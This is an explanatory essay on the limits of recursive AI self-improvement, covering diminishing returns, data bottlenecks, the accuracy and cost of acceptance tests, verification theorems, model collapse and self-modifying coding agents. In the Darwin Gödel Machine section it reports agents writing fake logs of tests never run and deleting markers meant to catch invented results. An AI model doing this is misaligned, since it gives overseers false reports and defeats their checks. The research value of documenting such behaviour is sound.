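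The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects AI to progress in AI research as it did in mathematics, where it went from failing at addition to solving famous problems in about three years. He argues that both fields have answers a computer can check, and that both reward persistence and the ability to combine ideas from neighbouring areas. An automated researcher that worked day and night at ten times a person's speed would do about 50 times as much work in a week. But a program can often check a proof much faster than a developer can test a new training method.

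The same article cites the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas in support of Naam. They found that AI progress has accelerated but each unit of progress has cost more than the last, and their model suggests that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. These data also come from years when hardware was growing, so the strength of the software loop remains very uncertain.

### When improvements exist but do not fit together

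A loop could weaken even with many improvements left to find, if each one took more work to add to an increasingly complicated system. In *Lossy self-improvement*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert (2026) accepts that AI will become central to building AI, but expects progress to be closer to linear than explosive. A runaway loop needs models that keep producing better models, gains that get larger each time, and no new sources of friction. He expects friction to undermine all three.

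The main source of friction in his account is that the more scientists understand about intelligence, the harder it becomes to understand more, which Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen called the complexity brake. Similarly, in engineering, a change that improves one part of a model's training can make another part worse. If every part can affect every other, a system with 10 parts has 45 pairs to check, and one with 100 parts has 4,950. Lambert estimates that more than 90% of the difficulty in post-training, the work done on a model after pretraining, is in getting the last 1–3% of performance, especially without making the model worse at other tasks.

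AI agents are good at improving a single score, as in Karpathy's autoresearch. Lambert thinks the best human researchers have the different skill of making many ideas work together. A better score also may not make a model more useful to its users. In terms of Burtsev's model, Lambert expects χ to be low, because many of the agents' improvements will not survive in the finished system, and σ to rise as the system becomes more complicated.

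The passage on the complexity brake that Lambert quotes also cites a study in which patents per thousand people peaked between 1850 and 1900. This is weak evidence, since changes in law and business also affect patenting, and technology kept advancing after 1900. Engineers can also limit complexity by dividing a system into parts that affect each other less. Lambert wrote in March 2026, before METR found that Anthropic's models were gaining capability about 1.9 times as fast as before. That change could fit two straight lines, the second steeper, but not a single one.

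### Which inputs run out?

A self-improving system also needs outside inputs, such as human-written text, expert knowledge, experience of the physical world and tasks whose answers it can check. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* reports that AI companies now spend billions of dollars a year on outside data.

A developer can train a model on the same text many times, but the model learns less with each repetition, and eventually the developer runs short of text that can teach it anything new. People keep writing, and some older material is still missing from the training data. Hindustan Times' *Will artificial intelligence soon escape human control?* gives the example of scientific papers that nobody has digitised. A company may have to negotiate for these, and faster AI systems might not shorten the negotiations.

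A model can also run out of tasks with checkable answers to learn from. In reinforcement learning, it learns from the difference between its successful and failed attempts. If it succeeds with probability p, the variance of a pass-or-fail reward is p(1 − p). This is 0.25 when the model succeeds half the time, about 0.01 when it succeeds 99% of the time, and zero when it always succeeds, which leaves no difference to learn from.

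A system can renew this stock on its own machines, at least in mathematics and programming. Transformer describes how AI can write large numbers of maths problems and keep those whose answers pass a check. AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program, mastered chess in four hours by playing against itself, which gave it a stronger opponent as it improved. Generating data takes computation, though. Transformer cites guesses that AI companies already use around 20% of their computation for this, and on fixed hardware any increase would leave less for other work. The new data also need a reliable check, because models that train on their own unchecked output can get worse.

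Many other fields have no simple way to check an answer. Forethought points out that performance in those fields might level off even with unlimited effective computation.

Experts' knowledge is harder to generate. Peter McIntyre, whose company builds training environments for AI developers, told Transformer that some environments require specialists in attacking AI systems, and that the supply of top specialists is limited. Tom Reed, a former researcher at the research organisation GovAI, argues that much of what AI research requires is in people's heads or depends on studies that nobody has done. Even if every employee of the chipmaker TSMC wore a camera and described their work aloud, Reed would expect the first useful data to take months to collect and the first attempt to learn from the data to fail.

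Tom Davidson of Forethought is more optimistic, because people show that it is possible to learn from far less data than AI uses now. A teenager needs about 20 hours of practice to learn to drive, a tiny fraction of what Waymo needed for its self-driving cars. The teenager also spent years learning to see, move and predict what other people will do, but those years too involved far less data than AI systems use. Learning more efficiently would be a software improvement, so fixed hardware does not rule it out. But it would not help with Reed's other point, because a system cannot learn from a study that nobody has done.

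Experts' time and experience of the world do not run out, but only a limited amount of each becomes available every month. No amount of computation can replace watching how a company fares over ten years. A shortage would therefore slow the loop to the pace at which new information arrives, but would not end it. It would slow research on AI software less than research in most fields, because many AI software experiments run on the machines.

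The psychologist Steven Pinker makes a general version of this argument, which Alexander quotes in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*. Pinker writes that any intelligent system is limited by knowledge it can get only through observation and experiment. Alexander replies that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3, that later models will be more intelligent still, and that at some point they will surpass people. Pinker's limit has not stopped progress so far, but the supply of data was growing during that time, so past progress does not show how far a system could go with little new information.

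### How high could the ceiling be?

A system on fixed hardware could not improve forever, even with every input it needed, because only a finite number of different programs can fit in its memory. The room for improvement depends on how much better the best of those programs is than today's systems.

In *Can Intelligence Explode?*, Hutter (2012) imagines a society of intelligent programs with a fixed supply of computation. He thinks they would invent new things, as people do, but considers an intelligence explosion among them implausible, even if their algorithms improved. He gives little argument for this judgment, though elsewhere in the paper he explains why intelligence might have an upper limit.

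Hutter defines intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. His measure runs from 0 to 1 and averages a system's performance over all the environments it might face, giving more weight to simpler ones. A theoretical system called AIXI has the highest possible score, but it would need infinite computation. Hutter also considers a simpler world in which the only task is to play noughts and crosses. Perfect play is easy to learn, and no system can be more intelligent in that world than one that plays perfectly, however fast it thinks. Perfect play also exists in chess, but finding it would take an enormous search, so better software on a fixed set of machines could improve play only up to a practical ceiling well below perfection.

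Whether intelligence has a ceiling can depend on the scale used to measure it. If a system's intelligence I approaches a maximum of 1, the quantity 1/(1 − I) grows without limit. An improvement from 0.99 to 0.999 raises I by less than 1% but multiplies 1/(1 − I) by ten. Hutter finds I the more natural scale, but notes that a tiny advantage may decide who wins a competition.

Hutter doubts that humans are close to the top of his scale of intelligence, though he cannot rule it out. Humans are more intelligent than dogs, and he sees no good reason why the series should end with humans.

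The human brain also suggests that existing machines could do more. Hutter cites estimates that it performs the equivalent of 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ operations per second, or roughly 10²⁴ to 10²⁵ over 30 years. 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips could perform that many in seven hours to three days, while a training run of 10²⁶ operations would take them a month. If researchers found a learning method as efficient as the brain's, existing machines could produce a new expert every few days and then copy it. The estimates for the brain are very uncertain, and they leave out the head start that evolution gives a child. There is also no reason to think that evolution found the best possible way to learn.

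A loop may still stop far below the best program its machines could run. Forethought lists ceilings that depend on the approach as well as the hardware, and says progress might stall even earlier because of limitations in the AI system that started the loop. For example, a system that was good only at improving neural networks might never discover a better alternative to them. Growing complexity could also stop the loop before it reached any optimum.

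Past growth reveals little about a distant ceiling. In the logistic model, a standard description of growth towards a limit, the percentage growth rate is proportional to 1 − A/K, where A is capability and K is the ceiling. At a thousandth of the ceiling, the growth rate has fallen by only 0.1%, and at a hundredth by 1%. Measurements of AI progress are far too noisy to detect either change. By the time the growth rate had fallen by 20%, capability would be at a fifth of its ceiling, with just over two doublings left.

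## Can a system reliably judge changes to itself?

As improvements become harder to find, a larger share of the changes a system proposes will be useless or harmful. The acceptance test then has to reject more bad changes for every good one it passes, so a test that was accurate enough at the start may not be accurate enough later.

### How accurate does the test need to be?

Suppose that a share p of proposals are good, and that the test passes good proposals with probability t and bad ones with probability f. If a good change helps as much as a bad one hurts, gains and losses balance when

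pt = (1 − p)f

Suppose a test passes 80% of good changes and 5% of bad ones. If 100 out of 1,700 proposals are good, the test passes 80 good changes and 80 bad ones, and the system ends up no better than it started. When fewer than 1 proposal in 17 is good, the system gets worse, even though the test rejects 95% of bad changes. The table shows how accurate a test that passes 80% of good changes has to be as good proposals become rarer.

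| Share of proposals that are good | Share of bad changes that can pass before the system loses ground |
|---|---|
| 1 in 5 | 20% |
| 1 in 17 | 5% |
| 1 in 100 | 0.8% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.08% |

A loop can therefore start making the system worse while there are still improvements to find, because good changes have become so rare that the bad ones its test lets through outweigh them. Passing more of the good changes does little to prevent this, since even passing all of them would only move the break-even point from 1 good proposal in 17 to 1 in 21. The size of the changes matters more. If a typical bad change does ten times as much harm as a good one does good, the system gets worse unless at least 5 proposals in 13 are good.

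The test's mistakes do much less harm if bad changes are undone later. Suppose later checks find and reverse 90% of the bad changes that passed the test. Only 0.5% of bad proposals then do lasting harm, and the break-even point moves from 1 in 17 to 1 in 161. If the later checks also mistakenly reverse 10% of the good changes, the break-even point is 1 in 145.

This calculation requires later checks that can detect what the acceptance test missed. Keeping a record of each change also helps, as *Self-Harness* (2026) recommends after experiments in which language models edited their own instructions and tools. Developers can then remove one bad change and keep the later ones that do not depend on it. Otherwise they have to return to a version from before the bad change and lose every improvement made since.

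*Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) points out that restoring an old version of a system does not recover the computation already spent, or the opportunities the system would have had on a different path. *Self-Evolving Agent Harness* (2026) adds that a rollback reverses only the effects its recovery system covers. For example, restoring an agent's code does not take back an email it has sent or a payment it has made.

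### What does checking cost?

Suppose that a system succeeds at about half the tasks it attempts, and that a change raises its success rate by one percentage point. A developer wants to pass such a change 80% of the time, and to pass a change that makes no difference only 5% of the time. This takes about 31,000 independent trials of each version. The formula is roughly

n = 2 × 0.25 × (1.645 + 0.842)² / d²

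where d is the gain (0.01 for one point) and 0.25 is the variance of a pass-or-fail trial at a 50% success rate. The two numbers in brackets come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% and the 80%. A 10-point gain takes only about 310 trials per version. If each trial takes a minute, testing both versions occupies one machine for 43 days in the first case and about ten hours in the second.

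Harmful changes are easier to reject than useless ones. A change that lowered the success rate by a point would pass the 31,000-trial test only about once in 55,000 attempts. Telling a one-point gain from a one-point loss with the same error rates takes only about 7,700 trials per version. Giving both versions the same tasks can also reduce the number of trials needed. If their results differ on only 5% of tasks, about 3,100 tasks are enough to detect a one-point gain.

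Running more trials reduces random error but doesn't correct a biased test. If a change makes the system two points better at the test's tasks but one point worse at the tasks users bring, a larger test with the same bias only makes the system more likely to accept the change. *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (2026) therefore counts a change as an improvement only if it raises the expected score on users' tasks, rather than just on the test's.

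Testing more changes also requires more trials per change. If 1,000 useless changes each have a 5% chance of passing, about 50 will pass. Wu and colleagues instead limit the chance of even one mistake in the whole run to 5%, and divide this allowance among the tests. In one version, the k-th test may pass a useless change with probability 0.05/(k(k + 1)), which gives 2.5%, 0.83%, 0.42% and so on. These allowances never add up to more than 5%, but they shrink, so later tests need more evidence. By the formula above, detecting a one-point gain takes about 39,000 trials per version in the first test, 86,000 in the tenth and 138,000 in the hundredth.

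Wu and colleagues tried this method on a program that calculates areas under curves and can use seven levels of precision. They ran it 2,000 times for 40 rounds each. When changes only had to pass a quick check on eight tasks, 76.5% of runs adopted at least one that was not an improvement. Adding the stricter test eliminated these mistakes and raised the final success rate from 75.8% to 77.7%, but it took 8.9 times as many evaluations. When the program's answers had to be more precise, the quick check made no mistakes, so adding the stricter test brought no benefit.

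A separate set of simulations compared the shared 5% allowance with giving every test its own 5%. Nearly all the mistakes that the shared allowance prevented were accepting changes with no effect, which are harmless, so preventing them was less valuable. The shared allowance also led the system to reject more real improvements.

Testing can also be quick. In the same paper's image-recognition experiment, training three candidate models took 70 minutes, while comparing the best one with its predecessor on 25,000 randomly drawn images took half a minute. One candidate had looked 0.4 points better during development. In the final comparison, it corrected 401 of its predecessor's errors but made 405 new ones, so it failed the test.

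But this compares two finished models. Showing that a new training method is better in general requires a complete training run for each trial, and a few hundred of those could use more compute than the method saves.

### Can a fallible test work forever?

Scrivens (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, considers a system that changes itself indefinitely and sets two requirements for it. The chances of accepting an unsafe change, summed over all rounds, must stay below a fixed limit, and the number of good changes accepted must grow without limit.

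The requirements conflict if good and bad changes can get the same test score. Suppose good changes score one standard deviation higher than bad ones on average. A cut-off that passes 5% of bad changes passes 26% of good ones, but a cut-off that passes one bad change in a million passes only 87 good ones in a million. If the system makes a million proposals and is allowed one mistake in total, it can accept at most about 87 good changes. Scrivens proves that for most ways of tightening the test over time, the expected number of accepted improvements stays finite even if the system runs forever. A companion paper, *Empirical Validation of the Classification-Verification Dichotomy for AI Safety Gates* (2026), tried 18 test configurations, and none met both requirements.

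Scrivens acknowledges an exception to the proof, in which a test that tightens slowly enough may meet both requirements. The proof also assumes that the evidence about each change never improves. Even on fixed hardware, a system can run progressively longer tests, which separate good changes from bad ones more clearly but slow the loop. A system that can reverse its mistakes does not need to keep their total number below a fixed limit. The result matters most where a single bad change could do permanent harm.

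Scrivens proposes replacing the score with a proof. In a demonstration on GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, the test accepted a change only if it was small enough for a mathematical bound to guarantee safe behaviour. It accepted 35% of the safe changes and none of the unsafe ones, though the guarantee relied on estimates of how sensitive the model was. But a proof that a change is safe does not show that it is an improvement.

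### Why no test is right about every program

In October 2026, Moser and colleagues proved in *The Self-Improvement Problem* that no automatic test can always reach a verdict while accepting every improvement and rejecting everything else. The proof works even for a very simple measure of quality, in which a program scores 1 if it stops and outputs 1 when given the input 0, and scores 0 otherwise.

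Suppose a perfect test existed, and let P be a program that outputs 0 and so scores 0. Let Q be a program that runs the test on the proposal to replace P with Q, then chooses its output to make the verdict wrong. If the test accepts Q, Q outputs 0, so the test has accepted a change that is not an improvement. If the test rejects Q, Q outputs 1, so the test has rejected an improvement. The test is wrong in both cases, so no perfect test can exist. Q has to run the test on its own code, and a standard theorem by the logician Stephen Kleene guarantees that such a program is possible.

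Changing the design of the test does not help. If the test makes random choices and is wrong up to a third of the time, an ordinary program could work through all the possible choices and take the more probable verdict, which would give the perfect test that the theorem rules out. Keeping the test's code secret makes Q harder to write, but the test would still be wrong about Q. Even the easier task of finding one improvement in any list that contains some cannot be guaranteed. The theorem does not cover tests that consult a person.

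The guarantee holds again if the measure of quality has a time limit and the list of proposals is finite. Suppose a program scores 1 only if it outputs 1 within a million steps. A test can then run each of 100 candidates for a million steps and choose one that succeeds. Q is no longer a problem, because it would have to run the whole test, which it cannot do within a million steps.

However, a time limit can hide a decline. Moser and colleagues construct a series of updates in which the measured score rises every time while the true score falls. For example, a program might be able to solve all ten tasks in a test, but too slowly for the time limit. Each update makes it fast enough at one more task but unable to solve another that it was already too slow at.

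| Version | Solved in time (measured score) | Solved too slowly | Not solved | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| After 1 update | 1 | 8 | 1 | 9 |
| After 2 updates | 2 | 6 | 2 | 8 |
| After 3 updates | 3 | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| After 4 updates | 4 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| After 5 updates | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |

All five updates would pass even a test that measured the time-limited score perfectly. The decline can happen without cheating, although some AI systems have also learned to exploit flaws in their tests. Comparing the latest version with the original on the same test would not reveal the problem, because the score has risen from 0 to 5. Moser and colleagues recommend occasionally testing with a longer time limit, which would show that the original could solve twice as many tasks as the latest version.

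The impossibility theorem restricts real systems much less than it might seem to, because a loop does not need to accept every improvement. By the break-even calculation, a test that never passes a bad change allows progress even if it passes only 1% of good ones. The theorem permits such a test, and Moser and colleagues state that their result does not rule out self-improvement.

The theorem also concerns programs that can run forever with unlimited memory. Fixed hardware has finite memory, so a program running without outside input has a limited number of possible states. If it runs for more steps than there are states, it must be repeating itself and will never stop. A test could in principle wait for this to happen. But even 300 bits of memory have about 10⁹⁰ possible states, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, so waiting is hopeless in practice. For a real system,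 the obstacle is again the amount of computation that testing requires.

### Accepting only proven improvements

A system could avoid bad changes by accepting only those it can prove are improvements. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed such a design, the Gödel machine, in 2003. It starts with axioms that describe its hardware, its software, its goal and the probabilities of events in its environment. One part of its program works on its tasks while another searches for proofs. The machine switches to a new program when it finds a proof that switching would achieve more of its goal than carrying on with the current one. Carrying on includes searching for other changes, so the proof must also show that waiting for a better change would not be worthwhile. The machine can rewrite any part of itself, including the part that searches for proofs.

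If its axioms are true, the Gödel machine never makes a change that it should expect to make things worse. But Moser and colleagues show that it must miss infinitely many improvements. With their simple score, proving that program Q is better than program P requires proving that P never outputs 1, and no set of true axioms is enough to prove this for every program that never outputs 1.

The practical difficulties are greater, because nobody knows how to prove that a change to a large neural network will make it a better researcher. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) also argues that the probabilities in the axioms are assumptions, so a proof about the outside world is no more reliable than a statistical calculation. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) reports that practical systems have replaced proofs with statistical estimates and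 outside benchmarks, including several systems with Gödel in their names. Proofs remain useful for narrow changes. For example, they can show that a faster program gives the same answers as a slower one.

### The Löbian obstacle

A system that relies on proofs has a further difficulty if its successor will make its own decisions. Suppose a system acts only after proving from its axioms that the action is good, and it wants to build a successor with the same rule and axioms. It can't check all the successor's future actions in advance, so it needs a general argument: the successor will act only if it has proved that the action is good, and whatever it proves is true, so the action will be good.

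The system cannot prove the second step of this argument. The logician Martin Löb published a theorem in 1955 that shows why, and *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020) restates it. If a system can prove "if X is provable, then X is true", it can also prove X. A system that could prove that conditional for every X could therefore prove every statement, including false ones. So a consistent system can't prove that all its own proofs are correct, or that all the proofs of a successor with the same axioms are correct.

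The system may still be able to approve a successor that uses weaker axioms than its own, but that successor could then approve only one with even weaker axioms. Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff named this problem the Löbian obstacle in 2013. If each generation gives up one level of logical strength, a system that starts with ten levels can approve a series of only ten successors. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes a harder version of the problem, in which the successor also has to be more intelligent than the system that builds it.

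Logicians have proposed ways around the obstacle. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) uses a weaker notion than truth, called assertibility, and suggests restricting which parts of its code a machine may rewrite. It also notes that the machine can't prove its existing reasoning sound either, so the obstacle is no special reason to prefer its old code to the new. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) presents two logics of knowledge and belief that avoid the obstacle.

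The obstacle also barely affects systems that don't require proofs. Developers today adopt a new model because it has done well in tests, without proving that its reasoning is sound. Tests give them no guarantee, but they can keep adopting new models without running out of logical strength.

### Can a model learn from its own output?

A language model can produce unlimited training data for its successor. *On the Limits of Self-Improving in Large Language Models* (Zenil, 2026) explains why this is not enough to make the successor better. A language model assigns probabilities to texts. If its successor learns only to imitate the texts it produces, the best possible successor assigns the same probabilities.

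Imitation from a limited sample can also make things worse. Suppose each generation copies the frequencies in 1,000 random samples from the previous one. A rare kind of text will sometimes be missing from the samples, and then it can never return. In this simple model, a standard measure of diversity shrinks by a thousandth per generation on average, and halves after about 693 generations.

In January 2026, Zenil argued that a model must degenerate if the outside share of its training signal shrinks towards zero, and that fully autonomous self-improvement would meet this condition. A later revision corrects the claim, because the total outside influence matters more than the share in any one generation. If the outside shares in successive generations are 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, they shrink towards zero, yet only 1% of the model's original error remains after 99 generations, and the error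 keeps shrinking. If the shares are 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, the error never falls below half its original size.

The revision also allows this outside influence to come from sources other than people. For example, the rules of chess are enough for a program that generates all its own games.

Zenil compared small systems that had to work out the hidden program behind a sequence of bits. After 14 rounds, a system that trained on its own predictions could continue the sequences with 54% accuracy, close to guessing. A system that received outside checks at random points reached 99%, and one that chose which points to check reached 100%. All three were perfectly consistent with the evidence they had accepted, so consistency didn't show whether a system had improved.

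Chen and colleagues similarly found in their survey of the research that self-improvement has worked best where the check is strongest, as in formal proof, and worst where a model relies on its own assessment.

A closed system can still learn by thinking. A large number already determines its factors, for example, but finding them may be very useful. In the same way, more computation can bring out what is implicit in existing data, though it cannot supply facts about the world that the data do not contain.

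Zenil expects the hardest case to be a system that also has to improve its own tests. A chess program never needs new rules, but a system trying to become a better researcher may need better ways to measure research. It would then need evidence that the new measure is better than the old one.

### What can a system achieve by revising itself?

*A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (Lu, 2026) sets a limit on what a system can achieve by revising itself, even if it can rewrite every part of itself, including the procedure it uses to make revisions. As long as a computer can carry out each revision, a single ordinary program could simulate the whole process, however many revisions there are. The system therefore can't solve any problem that is beyond all computer programs, such as deciding for every program whether it will eventually stop. Outside help removes this limit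 only if the helper can answer questions that no program could.

Yampolskiy, in *On the Limits of Recursively Self-Improving AGI*, uses similar reasoning to reach the much stronger conclusion that no program can make itself more capable. The argument is that if a program can rewrite itself and then solve a problem, the rewriting is part of the solution, so the program could already solve the problem before the rewrite.

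Lu explains why this does not follow in practice. Revision can greatly extend what the program can do in a day, even though it does not extend what the program could do with unlimited time and memory. Lu's example is a program that keeps adding answers to a table, so it can answer more and more questions quickly. Lu says the theorem does not limit practical improvement. Fixed hardware would limit the table's size, but better methods could still save time.

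Lu also asks when a system that is learning from a teacher can safely stop consulting it. Suppose the system has to learn a rule about whole numbers. The rule adds up some of the last three binary digits of a number and gives 1 if the total is odd and 0 if it is even, but the system isn't told which digits. The teacher answers 0 for the number 3 (011 in binary), 1 for 5 (101) and 1 for 6 (110). These answers fit both a rule that adds the last two digits and a rule that uses only the third digit from the right, but the two rules give different answers for 1 (001). If the teacher had given the answer for 1 instead of 6, the three answers would have been enough to identify the rule.

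The system can know that three well-chosen questions are enough only because it knows the form of the rule. Lu proves that no procedure can read the code of two programs and always find a set of test questions that would tell them apart if they ever differ. In one of Lu's experiments, a learner that stopped once its predictions settled stopped too early in 193 of 600 trials. A system that stops testing a change because the results look stable could also stop too early.

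### Bugs that no test has noticed

Yampolskiy fears that bugs that seem harmless at first will build up and eventually break a self-improving system. Whether they do depends on how quickly the system replaces its old code. If each version adds ten hidden bugs and nothing removes them, the hundredth version has 1,000. If each version also replaces a fifth of the old code, and this removes a fifth of the old bugs, the number levels off at 50. Yampolskiy also suggests that most of the code may change from one generation to the next, which would keep the number even lower. But a system that grows with each version might add more new bugs each time, and old mistakes in training data could survive a complete rewrite of the code.

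Bugs in the acceptance test are more dangerous, because they let in other bad changes. Suppose a test starts by passing 5% of bad changes, and this share grows by a tenth with each version. After ten versions, the test passes 13%. If it still passes 80% of good changes, the break-even point has moved from 1 good proposal in 17 to about 1 in 7.

One precaution is to prevent the system from changing its own test. Wu and colleagues' method does not let the system alter the evaluator, the test data or the record of how much of the error allowance it has used. Their guarantee depends on this restriction, and any change to the test needs a separate argument. The restriction does not correct faults the test had at the start, and a fixed test may become too easy as the system improves.

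Developers can also plant known bugs and count how many their tests detect. If the tests find 90 out of 100, they probably catch about 90% of similar bugs that arise naturally. The estimate does not cover kinds of bug that nobody thought to plant.

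## What happened when AI systems were set to improve themselves?

Researchers have built and run many small self-improvement loops. Each loop could change only part of an AI system, such as a model's weights or the code around the model, and the rest stayed as people had set it. Some loops made large gains before levelling off, some made the system worse, and one ran for several weeks without ever completing its main task.

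### Training on a model's own output

In the simplest loop, each model trains on text that the previous one wrote. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues ran this loop in a study that *Nature* published in 2024. They trained a small language model on Wikipedia articles, had it write a new training set, trained the next model on that, and continued for nine generations. Only the weights could change, and nobody checked the text. The models got worse at predicting real Wikipedia articles, a decline the researchers called model collapse. The ninth-generation model continued a passage about medieval buildings with a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. The decline was much smaller when each generation's training set kept 10% of the original articles.

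Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues replied the same year that developers do not normally discard their old data. In their experiments, models collapsed when each new data set replaced the last, but not when new sets were added to the existing data. They proved that for linear regression, a simple statistical model, replacing the data makes the error grow in proportion to the number of generations, so it is 100 times as large after 100 generations. If the data accumulate, generation n supplies 1/n of the total and adds only about 1/n² of the original error. The sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … never exceeds 1.65, so the error never reaches twice its original size.

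This remedy takes more computation with each generation, because the hundredth trains on a hundred times as much data as the first. Joshua Kazdan and colleagues (2024) tested a version that would suit fixed hardware, in which each generation trains on a fixed-size sample of the accumulated data. Their models still got worse, but slowly.

Keeping the old data prevents a collapse but doesn't by itself make the model improve. For that, the loop needs a filter that keeps only the better outputs. In work presented in 2025, Yunzhen Feng and colleagues tested filters on two tasks, a matrix calculation and summarising news. Models trained on unfiltered output got worse at both tasks, but filtering prevented this even when the filter made some mistakes.

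A filter also limits how far a model can improve. Later in 2025, Bingji Yi and colleagues showed that, in linear regression, repeated training on filtered output brings early gains but then pulls the model towards whatever the filter treats as correct. Suppose the true value is 10 and the filter selects answers near 11. A model that starts at 15 will improve until it nears 11, but one that starts at 10.2 will get worse. Unless the filter is perfect, the gains level off and may reverse. Yi's team found the same pattern in a small image-generating model.

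Models that revise their answers without retraining have a similar problem. Chen and colleagues describe a study in which nine language models revised literary translations in seven language pairs. The revisions improved fluency and style but improved accuracy much less, and they shifted the text towards the reviser's own habits. An earlier study found that language models mostly could not correct their own reasoning without outside feedback, and sometimes made their answers worse. That study predates reasoning models, but researchers have acted on its finding, and nearly all the newer systems in the survey base their criticism on something external, such as the result of running a program.

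A shortage of computation did not cause these failures. More computation would only have let Shumailov's loop run through more generations of unchecked text.

### Why AlphaZero did not collapse

The 2017 program AlphaZero also learned entirely from data it had produced. Its weights could change, but people fixed the rules of the game, the design of the network and the learning method. Before each move, the program searched through possible continuations and usually found a better move than the network's first guess. The network then learned to imitate the result of the search, so its first guesses improved. The rules also determined who had won each game, regardless of what the network had predicted.

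AlphaZero learned chess over 700,000 training steps, using about 5,000 of Google's AI chips to play games against itself. In a 1,000-game match against Stockfish, then a leading chess program, it won 155, lost 6 and drew the rest. Its strength rose steeply early in training and then levelled off. Leela Chess Zero, a public project that uses the same approach, later became stronger with larger networks and more training, so AlphaZero had not exhausted what there was to learn about chess.

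*Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Andy Jones, 2021) reports an experiment on a simpler game that distinguishes running short of computation from running out of possible improvements. Jones trained programs of AlphaZero's type to play Hex on boards from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9. On each board, ten times as much computation added about 500 Elo points, enough to win about 95% of games against the weaker version. The gains continued until the program played perfectly, after which extra computation added nothing. Perfect play took about seven times as much computation for each cell added to the board's width. Jones could tell when a program had reached the limit because the limit is known for Hex, which is not true of AI research.

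### Agents that rewrite their own code

Schmidhuber's Gödel machine accepts only changes that it can prove to be improvements. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that tests changes instead of requiring proof. The system started with one coding agent, a short program that let Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet run commands and edit files. In each round, an agent studied its failures, chose a new feature and wrote it into its own code. The new agent then attempted a set of programming problems, and automated tests checked its solutions. The agents could not change the language model, the problems or the rule that chose which agent to modify next.

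After 80 rounds over about two weeks, the best agent solved 50% of the problems it attempted from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real faults in open-source software. The first agent had solved 20%. On Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The agents had learned to view files a few lines at a time, to replace a single passage instead of a whole file, and to write several solutions and choose the best.

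The system kept every agent that could still edit code, even if it scored lower than its parent. Any of these agents could be modified again, though high scorers had a better chance. Two ancestors of the final SWE-bench agent scored lower than their parents, so a rule that accepted only improvements would have discarded them. When Zhang and colleagues kept only the latest agent, one bad change made later improvements harder and the system performed worse.

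In a control experiment, the original agent made all the modifications. The gains soon tapered off, which suggests that the improved agents were better at improving code. This is some evidence of feedback, though only within the narrow range of changes the experiment allowed.

The scores overstate the gain somewhat. The best Polyglot agent improved by 24 points on the 50 problems that the system used to compare agents, but by only 16.5 points on the full set. The highest of many noisy scores tends to be partly luck. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI declared in February 2026 that SWE-bench Verified had lost its value, because models had seen some of the problems in training and many of the tests rejected correct solutions. Memorised answers alone cannot explain the rise from 20% to 50%, since the first and last agents used the same model, but some of the new features may have helped the model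 use what it had memorised.

The researchers had planned to stop the run after 80 rounds, and they leave open whether a longer one would have improved the agent further. The frozen model was one limit. When they put the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet into the final agent, its score rose to 59.5%. The original agent scored 19% with that model, so the new features also helped a different model from the one they had evolved with.

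Some agents deceived themselves or their evaluators. *The Darwin Gödel Machine*, a summary by Sakana AI, which developed the system with the University of British Columbia, describes an agent that wrote a fake log showing that its code had passed tests it had never run. The log became part of the text the agent was working from, so the agent later treated its changes as tested. The researchers tried to get the system to fix this fault by rewarding agents that did not invent test results. Some agents got a perfect score by deleting the markers used to detect invented results, although their instructions forbade it. People noticed because the archive recorded every change.

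The scoring also had a less obvious weakness, because an agent that is good at fixing software may not be good at producing better agents. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes a successor, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, that rates each agent by the performance of its descendants. Its developers had found that an agent's own score was a poor predictor of how well its descendants would perform.

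Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperagents*, built agents that can also rewrite the procedure used to examine their failures and decide what to change. In the earlier version, people wrote that procedure and agents could not edit it. The language model, the tasks and the scoring stayed fixed. In the main experiments, the method for choosing which agent to modify was fixed too.

On Polyglot this brought no clear benefit. The score rose from 8.4% to 26.7% after 80 rounds, a gain similar to the earlier system's. The hyperagents did better on tasks other than coding. Their accuracy at predicting whether a conference had accepted a research paper rose from 0 to 71% in 100 rounds, though the zero is misleading because the first agent gave its answers in the wrong format. A version of the earlier system that people had adapted to the task reached 59%. With five runs of each, the difference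 between the two systems was not statistically significant.

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether the hyperagents had become better at improving agents. They took improvement procedures that had evolved on paper review and robotics, froze them, and used them to build agents that grade solutions to olympiad mathematics problems. After 50 rounds, the best grader built by the original procedure typically still scored zero, while the best one built by the evolved procedure scored 63%. Transferring the evolved procedure without the rest of the agent gave almost the same gain. The evolved procedures kept records of past scores and notes on what had gone wrong. One note recorded that a change had made the paper reviewer accept 94% of papers and that its accuracy had fallen from 61% to 52%.

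This head start had almost disappeared after 200 rounds of self-modification, when hyperagents with evolved procedures reached 64% and those starting from scratch reached 61%, again not a significant difference. Better improvers made faster progress but did not reach a clearly higher final score. Both groups may have approached the limit of what the frozen model could do, or of how well any grader could match the human grades, and the experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations. Zhang and colleagues do not claim to have shown self-accelerating improvement.

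### A robot that never reached the top shelf

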